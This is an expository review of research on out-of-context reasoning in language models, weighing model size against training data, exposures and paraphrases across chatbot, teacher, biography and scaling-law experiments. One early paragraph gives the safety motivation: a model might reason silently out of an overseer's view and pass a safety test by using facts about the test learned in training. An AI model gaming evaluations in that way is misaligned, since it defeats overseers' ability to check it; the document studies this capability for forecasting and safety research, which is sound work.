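# Model size or training data: what drives gains in out-of-context reasoning

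## Out-of-context reasoning and the four quantities that grow together

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numerical weights that store what the model learns. When someone later asks the model a question, the answer was often in the training text, and the model only has to reproduce it. In out-of-context reasoning, the answer was not in the training text, so the model has to work it out from things it learned in training. Neither those things nor the reasoning steps appear in the context, which is the prompt plus anything the model has written so far.

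Evans (2026), in the short primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, asks which writer won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If a model told to answer immediately replies "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably combined two facts that were not in the prompt, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won the prize that year. If the model writes out its steps instead, "1989" appears before the name, so the last step uses a year already in the text, which makes it in-context reasoning. A question that requires chaining two facts is called a two-hop question, and the unnamed middle item, here the year 1989, is the bridge entity.

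Evans concedes that often nobody knows for sure whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had memorised it. Researchers usually try to rule out memorisation by picking combinations that hardly anyone would have written down.

Researchers test the ability in three forms: chaining facts, acting on a description, and inferring a hidden rule from scattered examples. To test the second, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, finetuned models (gave them a further, smaller round of training) on statements about invented chatbots, for example that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, and a model passed by replying in German. In tests of the third form, each training document might give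 one input and one output of an unnamed function, and the model must then write down the function without any examples in the prompt. Evans notes that some of that reasoning arguably happens during training, while the model is finding a compact way to store the data.

Interest in out-of-context reasoning comes largely from AI safety. An overseer can read the reasoning a model writes out but not the reasoning it does silently, and a model could in principle pass a safety test by using facts about the test that it learned in training. Berglund and colleagues wanted to forecast when such abilities would arrive, and they reported that larger models did better on their task. Scores on similar tests have tended to rise with each generation of models since. But how to forecast further gains depends on what drives them. One can extrapolate from model size if that is the cause. If the scores instead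 depend on how often the training text states the facts, a small model with the right data might develop these abilities first, and a very large one might still fail on obscure facts.

### Size, tokens, mentions and wordings

Model size means parameter count, written N, which is the number of trained weights in a model. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts for a well-known set of models differed from those given by a standard formula by up to 15.2%, though this didn't change any of the main conclusions. Size is harder to define for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only part of the network. *Training tokens per parameter*, a table the research organisation Epoch AI compiled from developers' reports, lists Kimi K2 with about 1 trillion parameters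 in total and 32 billion active ones, so whether it counts as a huge or medium model depends on which count is used.

D is the number of training tokens, the word pieces that the model processes in pretraining, the long first phase of training, counting repeats. It can differ considerably from the size of the dataset. In Epoch AI's table, for example, Skywork-13B processed 3.2 trillion tokens from a dataset of 6 trillion, so nearly half of the dataset was not used.

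Entity frequency is how often the training data mentions a person, place or thing. Researchers use it as a proxy for *exposures*, the times the model reads a given fact in training, in any wording, because they usually cannot count exposures directly. For example, a footballer's name may appear in ten thousand match reports, but his date of birth in only six of them. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) measures frequency by the number of scholarly works on a topic. It notes that a topic with more works has both more facts and more repetition of each fact, and that this measure cannot separate the two.

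Another quantity is the number of paraphrases, meaning differently worded statements of the same fact. If a hundred websites copy one press release word for word, the model gets a hundred exposures to one wording, whereas if a hundred reporters each write up the story, it gets a hundred exposures and a hundred wordings. The difference matters because Berglund and colleagues' models learned to act on the descriptions only after the experimenters had reworded them many times, and exact copies were not enough.

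Exposures also differ in whether they combine the facts that a chained question requires. A biography that gives Swift's year of birth and a list of laureates that gives Cela's prize are single-fact exposures. A trivia page with the sentence "Cela won the Nobel Prize in the year Taylor Swift was born" is a compositional exposure, because it links the two facts, and a model that has read it may need no reasoning to answer the question. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) treats this distinction as central, as its title suggests.

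### Why they rise together

Suppose a developer keeps the mixture of data fixed, with the same proportions of encyclopedias, news, code and so on, and merely trains for longer. A fact that turns up at some rate r per token then gets

exposures = r × D.

Doubling the tokens doubles, on average, the exposures to each fact and the mentions of each entity. The number of wordings also grows, but it can grow more slowly because some of the new text repeats old text. If the developer runs out of text and starts a second pass over the same data, exposures keep rising but the number of wordings stops growing.

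That ties three of the quantities to D. What ties D to N is money. Training a model takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find the best trade. One of their three methods fits the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, with the formula

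L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The term in N is the penalty for a finite model, and the term in D is the penalty for finite training data. Minimising L while holding 6ND fixed gives a best N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and a best D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). When α and β are about equal, both exponents are about one half, so with a hundred times the compute, the best model should be about ten times larger and trained on about ten times the text. The fitted formula gave exponents of 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data, and the other two methods were even closer to an even split. In practice the rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly describes that figure more as a calibration against real training runs than as a result derived from the fitted coefficients.

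Now take a fact that the training text states once per 100 million tokens. A compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters reads about 20 billion tokens, and so meets the fact 200 times. A compute-optimal model with 10 billion parameters reads about 200 billion tokens and meets it 2,000 times. Say the larger model can use the fact in a two-hop question and the smaller one cannot. Was it the tenfold size or the tenfold exposure? Nothing in a comparison of those two models can settle it. One would need the other two combinations as well, the last two rows here:

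| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Exposures to the fact | Training compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 200 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 200 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

The last two rows take the same compute to train, so comparing them directly compares the effects of size and data. Even the full grid can't show whether a gain from more data comes from more exposures to this fact or from more of everything else, including general language practice, because ten times the tokens increases both tenfold. To distinguish these effects, an experimenter has to change r itself, for instance by planting invented facts at chosen rates.

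Compositional exposures follow the same formula. Suppose a sentence that combines the two facts appears once per 100 billion tokens. In the compute-optimal pair, the smaller model would see 0.2 such sentences on average and the larger would see 2. If the sentences fall at random, the smaller model has about an 18% chance of reading at least one, and the larger about 86%. A sharp improvement between the two models could therefore look much like a new ability to reason, even if it came from having read such a sentence.

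The question of how much of a gain came from size and how much from data may have no single answer, because when two causes interact, the credit due to each depends on which one changes first. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found such an interaction in a grid of 404 training runs, where raising N and D together lowered the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula leaves this out because it simply adds the two penalties, which implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. *Skaling* proposes raising the sum of the penalties to a fitted power instead. This result concerns prediction loss and is not direct evidence about reasoning, but it would be surprising if the effects of size and data were easier to separate there.

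Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately distorted the parameter counts in four ways and found that the 20-to-1 rule held despite sizeable errors. Videau and colleagues give more reason to doubt the rule. The gap between the best ratio under their formula and the best ratio under the additive one grows with compute, reaching a factor of 100 at the scale of frontier models, and their formula fits the measurements better.

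Developers have never followed the rule for long. Before 2022, most of the largest models were trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever their size, including GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Gopher with 280 billion. After 2022, developers moved towards training smaller models on more data, since small models are cheap to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that, among models with downloadable weights, tokens per active parameter have grown by a factor of 3.1 a year, and that recent models are at 20 times the ratio used for Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their rule. Model size has not always risen, either. Epoch AI's *frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, both probably about a tenth of GPT-4's size. These are outside estimates, as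 the companies do not publish the figures.

N and D usually grow together because developers choose to increase both, though not always. Meta's largest Llama model followed the usual pattern, going from 65 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens in early 2023 to 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens in mid-2024. But the 7-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2 were both trained on 2 trillion tokens, so a fact stated once per 100 million tokens appeared about 20,000 times in the training of each. Between Llama 2-70B and Llama 3-70B, size stayed the same while the number of tokens rose from 2 trillion to 15 trillion.

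### Recall, composition and shortcuts

A model can fail a two-hop question because it lacks one of the facts, or because it has both and does not put them together. It can also succeed without putting anything together. Asked for the native country of a Japanese politician's mother, a model may say "Japan" without ever having identified the mother. Any such route to the right answer, including a memorised combination from a trivia page, is a shortcut. That gives

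multi-hop accuracy = (chance of recalling all the facts) × (chance of combining them, once recalled) + (successes from shortcuts).

Recall is answering a question about a single learned fact, so a tester can estimate the first factor by asking about each fact alone. The composition rate, which estimates the second factor, is the share of multi-hop questions that a model answers correctly among those whose single facts it recalls. This estimate is less accurate when the test allows shortcuts, because a lucky answer of "Japan" still counts as correct.

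Because two-hop accuracy is a product, better recall can look like better reasoning. Suppose a model recalls each fact 60% of the time, the two recalls are independent, and it combines recalled facts half the time. With no shortcuts, its two-hop accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 18%. If recall rises to 90% and nothing else changes, accuracy rises to about 40%. Someone who saw only the two-hop scores would conclude that the model had become more than twice as good at reasoning, when only its recall had improved. With chains of four facts, the same rise in recall multiplies accuracy by about five.

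Smith and colleagues found evidence that recall depends on both model size and training data. They asked 16 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and accurate. Recall quality followed an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of log parameter count and log topic frequency, so a larger model can make up for a rarer topic, and vice versa. Those two variables accounted for 60% of the variation. But the formula has no term for training tokens, so any gain from the extra text that larger models were trained on is counted as an effect of size.

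Hoffmann and colleagues' own test pulls size and data in opposite directions. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters against Gopher's 280 billion, used the same training compute, and read more than four times as much text. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that models answer here from memory, Chinchilla scored 31.5% with five worked examples in the prompt and Gopher 24.5%. On TriviaQA it was 73.2% against 63.6%. A quarter of the size, then, and better recall. (The two models also differed in optimiser and slightly in data mixture, and a model that reads more text has more chances to have seen the test questions.)

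Learning facts takes parameters as well as text. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets to find the best split between size and text for each skill. Knowledge questions did best with more parameters than the standard optimum, while code, their proxy for reasoning, did best with more text. At the smallest budget they also varied the share of relevant text in the training mixture, and the difference remained. They guess that facts take up more room because they are harder to compress than code. The preference for parameters is compatible with the Chinchilla result, since Gopher was about four times too large for its budget and could exceed even an optimum that favours size. Writing code is very different from silently chaining two facts, though, so for composition the finding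 is at most a hint that size and data may affect the two factors differently.

Composition clearly seems to be a separate hurdle from recall. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that some models know both facts and still fail when the second fact falls outside the range of facts they were trained to combine. But the boundary between recall and composition is less sharp than the formula suggests. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a model can answer each single question correctly and yet recall the same fact too weakly inside the longer question. A tester would count this as a failure to combine the facts, when it is a failure of recall in a harder setting.

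Size can therefore help in two ways. The indirect effect comes from recall, since a larger model holds more facts and so has the ones it needs to combine for more questions. The direct effect is how much better the larger model combines facts that both models recall equally well. Data can help in the same two ways. More exposures to a fact strengthen recall, while more text in which somebody has already combined facts of that kind may teach the model to combine them, or may only supply shortcuts.

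An experiment that fixes the data and varies only N measures the total effect of size, both direct and indirect, which is what someone needs to know when deciding how large a model to train. It does not show that larger models reason better, because the whole gain could come from recall, as in the step from 18% to 40%. To find the direct effect, researchers can compare composition rates, but the facts a small model recalls tend to be famous ones, which may be easier for models of any size to combine.

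## Invented chatbots: the same finetuning data, models of several sizes

The claim that out-of-context reasoning improves with model size goes back to the chatbot experiments that Berglund and colleagues published in 2023. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) credits them with introducing the subject, though they took the term "out-of-context" from Krasheninnikov and colleagues. Berglund's team invented the chatbots, so no model's pretraining data could have described them. The team also controlled how often each model was trained on each description, and in how many wordings, so they could vary model size while keeping the new facts the same.

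Each of the seven chatbots has an animal's name and one job. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Kakapo picks the name out of a text, and Narwhal labels a text as positive or negative. Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The finetuning documents describe these jobs but contain no examples of them.

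The usual test prompt names a chatbot and gives it an input, such as a question about the weather, and the model writes the chatbot's reply. The experimenters asked each chatbot 100 questions, marked every reply right or wrong, and averaged the scores across the seven chatbots. They tested six base models (models not trained to follow instructions), four from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and two from Meta's LLaMA-1 family. The largest, GPT-3-175B, scored 2% before any finetuning.

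### Repeats and paraphrases

The first attempt failed. Berglund and colleagues wrote one sentence about each chatbot and finetuned GPT-3-175B on 300 copies of each sentence, for up to five passes. The model never scored above 6%, and one pass worked better than five. They attributed even the difference between 2% and 6% to noise in the automatic scoring of one task.

The researchers then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways. A typical rewrite was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin." Accuracy rose to 17%, though the finetuning data contained no examples of any chatbot answering prompts.

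Another test varied the share of documents that were paraphrases instead of repeats, while keeping the total number of finetuning documents fixed. Accuracy was about zero with no paraphrases, but GPT-3-175B scored clearly above the baseline once one document in ten was paraphrased. Because the total was fixed, extra exposures cannot explain the gain. The varied wording is the obvious explanation, although ChatGPT sometimes added information when rewriting sentences, and the experimenters left open why rewording helps.

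*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports a related effect in a controlled setting. A model drew inferences from a small finetuning set, and adding them to the set improved how well a finetuned model could use the data. Experiments with synthetic biographies address the separate question of whether wordings matter as much in pretraining.

When comparing model sizes, Berglund and colleagues added descriptions of three more chatbots to the finetuning data, along with 50 demonstrations of each, such as a reply in French to "How are you?" None of these three chatbots appears in the test, but the demonstrations let a model learn that descriptions predict behaviour. GPT-3-175B reached 37% with these additions.

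### Scores at six sizes

The larger models were not pretrained on more text than the smaller ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, gives 300 billion tokens for every size. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports 1 trillion tokens for both the 7-billion and the 13-billion-parameter model. Only the two larger LLaMA models, which Berglund and colleagues did not use, got more. Relative to its size, the largest GPT-3 model had by far the least text, at under two tokens per parameter compared with about 750 for the smallest.

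The table shows the scores on the usual prompt. The last column averages the published scores for the six chatbots other than Quokka. These averages are approximate because the GPT-3 scores for individual chatbots have only one decimal place.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | All seven chatbots | Without Quokka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.4 billion | 24 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 24 | 14% | 2% |
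| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 32 | 29% | 18% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 96 | 37% | 25% |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 billion | 32 | 22% | 13% |
| LLaMA-1 | 13 billion | 40 | 23% | 11% |

Among the GPT-3 models, accuracy rises with each increase in size. But nearly all of the two smallest models' correct answers come from Quokka, the chatbot whose task is to repeat a memorised sentence. On the other six tasks, they do no better than an untrained model, and improvement begins somewhere between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

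Berglund and colleagues report that performance improves with size in both families, but the evidence for LLaMA looks weak. The larger model is one point ahead with Quokka included and two points behind with it excluded, and on antonyms it scored 31%, against 51% for the 7-billion model. But a doubling of size is a small step, and with three finetuning runs per model, a real effect could easily go undetected.

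The GPT-3 trend is sturdier. It appeared with several other prompts, and again when the experimenters replaced their chatbots' jobs with ten tasks from a public collection. The steepness does vary. With a prompt in the same format as the demonstrations, the four models scored 14%, 18%, 20% and 42%, so most of the gain came in the last step instead of the middle one. (That format invites the model to write down its reasoning first, so some of the 42% may not be out-of-context at all.)

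In the two-hop version, the prompt identifies the chatbot only by its maker, as in the Latent AI example, or by a feature such as a 64k context window. LLaMA-13B had the best score, 9%. A model that did one of the seven jobs perfectly and failed the rest would score 14%. Under one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German, which is hard to explain unless they had chained the two facts. Otherwise the scores were close to zero, which is too low to show much about the effect of size. Later two-hop tests on invented facts measure it better.

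### Recalling a description and acting on it

The chatbot experiments also distinguish recall from use. Berglund and colleagues asked finetuned models what each chatbot does, using 50 prompts that were not in the training data, and checked the replies for keywords. Given enough finetuning data, even the smallest GPT-3 model reached ceiling performance, but larger models needed fewer examples to get there.

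So the smallest model could report that Aardvark gives calling codes, but it scored zero when it had to answer as Aardvark. Failure to recall the description can't explain that score, at least not failure to recall it when asked directly. Models of different sizes differ mostly in how well they act on the description.

But acting on a description takes knowledge and skill as well as reasoning. To play Aardvark, a model must know the calling code for Zimbabwe, which it can only have learned in pretraining, and to play Pangolin it must be able to write German. A small model that lacks this knowledge or skill would fail even if the instructions were in its prompt.

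Berglund and colleagues checked this by putting the instructions in front of it. They placed the job description in the prompt, after some worked examples of following other instructions, and ran the same tasks with no finetuning. Small models did worse here too. At every size, accuracy was higher with the description in the prompt than with the description only in the finetuning data. The gap also widened between the 6.7-billion and the 175-billion GPT-3 models. One can write

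out-of-context accuracy = (accuracy with the description in the prompt) × (share that survives when the description is only in training).

In-prompt accuracy clearly rises with model size, so ordinary skill at the tasks could explain part of the trend. Over the last step up in size, it rises by more percentage points than out-of-context accuracy does, so greater skill could account for much of that step. Skill would explain the whole trend if the surviving share were the same at every size, but the share varies from model to model without a consistent pattern. Berglund and colleagues thought it would take larger models and less noisy experiments to find one. Their headline trend is therefore an upper limit on how much size improved the out-of-context part.

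### What the comparison isolates

Within each family, the models were trained on the same number of pretraining tokens and the same finetuning documents, so extra data cannot explain why the larger GPT-3 models did better. The experiment measures the total effect of size, which includes larger models' better German and their recall of more calling codes.

Larger models can also differ in depth, though, which is the number of layers that process each piece of text in turn. The two smallest GPT-3 models have 24 layers each and score the same on the six harder jobs. Scores rise only when the number of layers increases, to 32 and then to 96. This could mean that silent reasoning depends more on the number of layers than on the number of parameters. It could equally be a coincidence, since the networks also get wider at each step and the LLaMA models gained nothing from eight extra layers.

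Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that depth at answering time is the bottleneck. They taught models invented relations, such as a < b and b < c, by training only the numerical representations of the new symbols. The models mostly did better than chance at inferring relations such as a < c, though not reliably on every query, and the analysis suggested that the core of the reasoning happened during training.

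Finetuning settings differ too. Berglund and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, at 40% of each model's pretraining rate. The published pretraining rates are lower for larger models. If OpenAI's finetuning service used those rates, the smallest model's learning rate was five times the largest model's. They chose the 40% setting because it had worked on an earlier, simpler version of the task. They did not tune it for each size, so a better setting for the small models might narrow the gap.

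GPT-3 and LLaMA scores are not comparable because the models were finetuned with very different batch sizes, 8 documents for GPT-3 and 512 or 1,024 for LLaMA. One pass through 3,150 documents therefore updates the weights about 390 times for GPT-3 and fewer than ten times for LLaMA.

Controlling exposure also limits how widely the result applies. Every chatbot got 300 descriptions, far more than most real facts get in such a small body of text. When Berglund and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the finetuning set, up to 80% of the total, accuracy fell only modestly. But they did not vary model size and the number of exposures together, so the experiment does not show how many extra exposures would have made up for a smaller model.

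### Two early follow-ups that disagree

*Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) looked for the size trend again within months of the chatbot study, which Evans also co-wrote, and found only a very weak one. The models were finetuned on short profiles of invented teachers. In one version, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women. The finetuning set also contained general statements about countries that had no teacher profiles, such as that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. The experiment tested whether the model would follow the European pattern or the statement for an Italian teacher.

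Mostly it followed the pattern, with a nudge from the statement. Meinke and Evans measured the nudge as the change in the log odds of the gender in the statement,

effect = log(p / (1 − p)) with the statements − log(p / (1 − p)) without them.

The effects in the GPT-3 models, from smallest to largest, were 0.31, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.52. An effect of 0.52 would raise a probability of 20% to about 30%, whereas full belief in the statement would raise it to nearly 90%. After the experimenters added statements that matched the profiles, as evidence that such statements are true, the effects were 0.61, 0.56, 0.50 and 0.64. The largest model's effect was only 0.03 higher than the smallest's, though it has over 400 times the parameters. In Llama-2, the effect fell from 1.46 at 7 billion parameters to 0.99 at 13 billion. Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on the statements, but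 concluded that there was no clear scaling trend.

The two results can be reconciled. Any of these models can write "Male" or "Female", so the teacher task removes most of the ordinary skill that the chatbot jobs demand, and much of the size trend disappears with it. This fits the in-prompt comparison above. The teacher task also includes examples that contradict the statement, so a model could understand the statement and still give it little weight. There is one hint of a size effect when the task needs an extra step. When the prompt named a country's capital instead of the country, the effects were 0.08, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.31.

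Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested whether models can infer something that no training document states. In one of their five tasks, the finetuning data gave distances between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 km away. When asked afterwards to name the city, GPT-3.5 answered correctly 56% of the time on average across five such cities. In other tasks, the model had to infer a coin's bias from single flips, or a function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

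GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the experimenters ran on both, with the same data and settings. They had chosen the settings by testing only GPT-3.5, which if anything should have favoured the weaker model. On three of the four tasks, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, such as predicting the next flip, but was still better at stating the underlying fact, such as the bias. Its lead on those three therefore didn't come from learning the training task better.

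Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that was due to size. Treutlein and colleagues had no access to the models' architecture, training data or finetuning method, and they called for a careful study on a single model family. A newer model from the same company probably had more and better pretraining data, whatever its size. Their experiments also show that a model's accuracy with examples in its prompt is not always an upper limit on its accuracy after finetuning. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 training examples in its prompt than after finetuning on thousands of them.

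### Open models since 2025

These experiments all used models that are long outdated. More recent studies have finetuned open models of known sizes on new information, and their results support a modified version of the trend. Neither of the two studies below repeats the chatbot test.

For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented news items with five multiple-choice questions each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. They tested six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, struggled even with the news in the prompt. The models with 3 billion or more did well with the news in the prompt but badly after plain finetuning on it, so size alone did not close the gap between the two methods.

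Models improved when they wrote their own questions and answers about each news item, with the item in view, and then trained on those without it. Larger models gained more from this. Paraphrases helped the 14-billion-parameter model little, unlike in the chatbot experiments, perhaps because the test questions here ask for consequences of the news. The self-written answers can already contain such consequences, and a model trained on three worked examples of addiplication needs less reasoning for a fourth.

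Each model wrote its own training data, so larger models also had better data. To separate the effects of model size and data quality, Park and colleagues trained each of the six models on every model's data, using the mathematics and coding items. Success required both a good enough model and good enough data, with no smooth trade-off between them. A strong model trained on a weak model's data could still outperform the weak model, which is evidence that size matters when the finetuning data is held fixed.

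Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same data with identical settings. The data consisted of documents and questions that a 70-billion-parameter model generated about 265 long stories. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens at every size, and larger models needed fewer tokens. To match a system that looks up relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, the 14-billion model would need synthetic text 102 times the length of the original stories, and the 1.7-billion model 813 times. Both figures are extrapolations, because the runs stopped at about 50 times. The models could also write a short explanation before answering, so the test measures how well they absorbed the stories more than how well they reason without writing out their steps.

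Those two figures differ by a factor of about eight, as do the sizes of the two models. Finetuning compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the small and the large model would reach that level with nearly the same compute. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that on their mathematics items, models of 3 billion parameters and up reached about the same accuracy for the same finetuning compute. They call the evidence preliminary, and agreement between two rough estimates is weak support. But if the pattern holds, a larger model does better in these tests largely because it learns more from each token, and a smaller one can catch up by training on more text about the same facts. Below about 3 billion parameters that may not work, since a model that cannot use the news when it is in the prompt is unlikely to use it from memory.

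## Synthetic biographies: exposures, wordings and storage capacity

Finetuning experiments start from a model already trained on a vast amount of text, and nobody can count what it learned from that text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on only biographies of invented people. Three parts of their series concern knowledge: Part 3.1 covers answering questions from the biographies, Part 3.2 covers simple operations on the stored facts, and Part 3.3 covers how many facts fit into a model of a given size.

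A program gives each of 100,000 people a name and picks a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. The employer determines a sixth attribute, the city where the person works. The program then writes a six-sentence biography, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Because the attributes are random, general knowledge does not help a model predict them. The experimenters train the model only on these biographies, so they can set its size, the exposures and the wordings separately.

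In Part 3.1, the usual model had 124 million parameters and trained for 80,000 steps, which gave it about 540 exposures to each person. The number of steps stayed the same when each person had five biographies instead of one, so each biography appeared about 108 times. The wording therefore varied while total exposure to each person stayed about the same, as in the chatbot experiment with a fixed number of documents.

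Allen-Zhu and Li then finetuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on questions about the other half, counting only exact answers as correct. The model had been trained on these people's biographies but not on any questions about them.

| Biographies per person | Sentences | Order of sentences | Accuracy |
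|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one wording | same for everyone | 9.7% |
| 5 | five wordings | same for everyone | 41% |
| 1 | one wording | one random order per person | 4.4% |
| 5 | one wording | five random orders | 70% |
| 5 | five wordings | random order each time | 96.6% |

All the models had memorised the text. Given the start of a biography, they predicted the attribute words with well over 99% accuracy, but they differed in whether they could answer a question about it. Shuffling the same six sentences also helped more than rewording them in a fixed order (70% against 41%), so counting paraphrases alone would miss much of what helps models answer.

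A larger model and more exposures did not solve the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 682-million-parameter model on a single biography per person, with 1,350 exposures to each. It had 5.5 times the parameters and 2.5 times the exposures of the smaller model, but it still could not answer questions about the held-out people under any finetuning settings they tried.

### Why a memorised fact can be unusable

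In a biography with a fixed order, the model predicts the employer after reading the birth date, birth city, university and major, which together identify the person as well as the name does. So the model can learn, in effect, that somebody born on October 2, 1996, who studied at MIT works for Meta. This predicts the training text perfectly but doesn't help when a question gives only the name. If the sentences are in random order, the employer sometimes comes right after the name, and the model must then predict it from the name alone.

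To check this explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained models and fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to their internal activations at several points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was close to 100% from the first point, before the text had given any attribute. In another test, the model received only a person's name, and the probes' accuracy at identifying the attributes closely matched the finetuned model's accuracy at answering questions.

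This matters for two-hop questions because they too give only the first entity's name. If the model can reach the bridge entity only through three other facts about the person, it has no bridge entity to use for the second hop, even though it can recite the whole biography. Later experiments extend the biography design to two-hop questions.

Training data about other people can also raise accuracy on someone who has only one biography. When the experimenters mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with only one fixed biography per person. They also added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five shuffled biographies, to training data in which the other people had one each. Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though their own texts had not changed. Adding Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

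So whether a model can use a fact depends partly on the variety of its training text about other, similar facts. This makes recall harder to predict by counting a fact's own wordings. The web contains many varied biographies of famous people, which may be why real models can answer questions about obscure people whose details appear in only one wording.

### Bits per parameter

In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured storage in bits. A fact drawn from 2^b equally likely possibilities contains b bits. A birth city drawn from 200 possibilities contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and a birth date drawn from 67,200 contains about 16. The random attributes and a randomly chosen pronoun total 47.6 bits per person.

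To find how much of this a model has stored, they used its prediction loss on the names and attributes, leaving out the ordinary words around them. For K people and a model with N parameters, the capacity ratio is

R = K × [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / N.

Here N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. p₁ and p₂ are the model's average losses per person on the name and on the attributes. The formula counts all 47.6 bits if the model gives every correct attribute a probability of 1 (p₂ = 0), and none if it gives every combination the same probability (p₂ = ln S₀).

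With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, for biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people, and for both deep and shallow networks. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter, roughly half as much.

Wording hardly affected how much the models stored. When each person had one fixed biography, repeated 1,000 times, capacity was only slightly below 2 bits per parameter. But models trained on such data can use almost none of that knowledge to answer questions, whereas models trained on varied biographies can, as Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed by finetuning them on questions, as in Part 3.1. Only models filled to the limit lost some accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2.

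A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per total parameter. For storing facts, at least, the total number of parameters is a much better measure of size than the number used at a time.

### Trading parameters for exposures

Suppose a model has to learn 10 million facts, each a choice among about a million possibilities, or 20 bits. The facts total 200 million bits, so storing them takes 100 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 200 million at 1 bit per parameter. The table applies the same two rates to other sizes.

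| Parameters | Exposures to each fact | Room for | Facts stored, out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 100 | 50 million bits | 2.5 million |
| 50 million | 1,000 | 100 million bits | 5 million |
| 100 million | 100 | 100 million bits | 5 million |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 200 million bits | 10 million |
| 200 million | 100 | 200 million bits | 10 million |
| 200 million | 1,000 | 400 million bits | 10 million |

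(These are round numbers. Models came close to perfect accuracy when the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so 111 million parameters would be a safer choice than 100 million.)

Between 100 and 1,000 exposures, model size and exposure do substitute for each other. Doubling the parameters helps as much as increasing exposures tenfold, and training the 200-million-parameter model with 100 exposures takes a fifth of the compute of training the 100-million-parameter model with 1,000.

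More parameters can make up for fewer exposures, and the reverse, only within a range. Allen-Zhu and Li expect little or no gain from training past 1,000 exposures, so a model with 50 million parameters would hold at most about half of the facts, however often it saw them. A model with 200 million parameters holds all of them after 100 exposures, so there is nothing left to gain from more parameters or more repetition. Neither will make the facts usable if the text always presents them in the same way.

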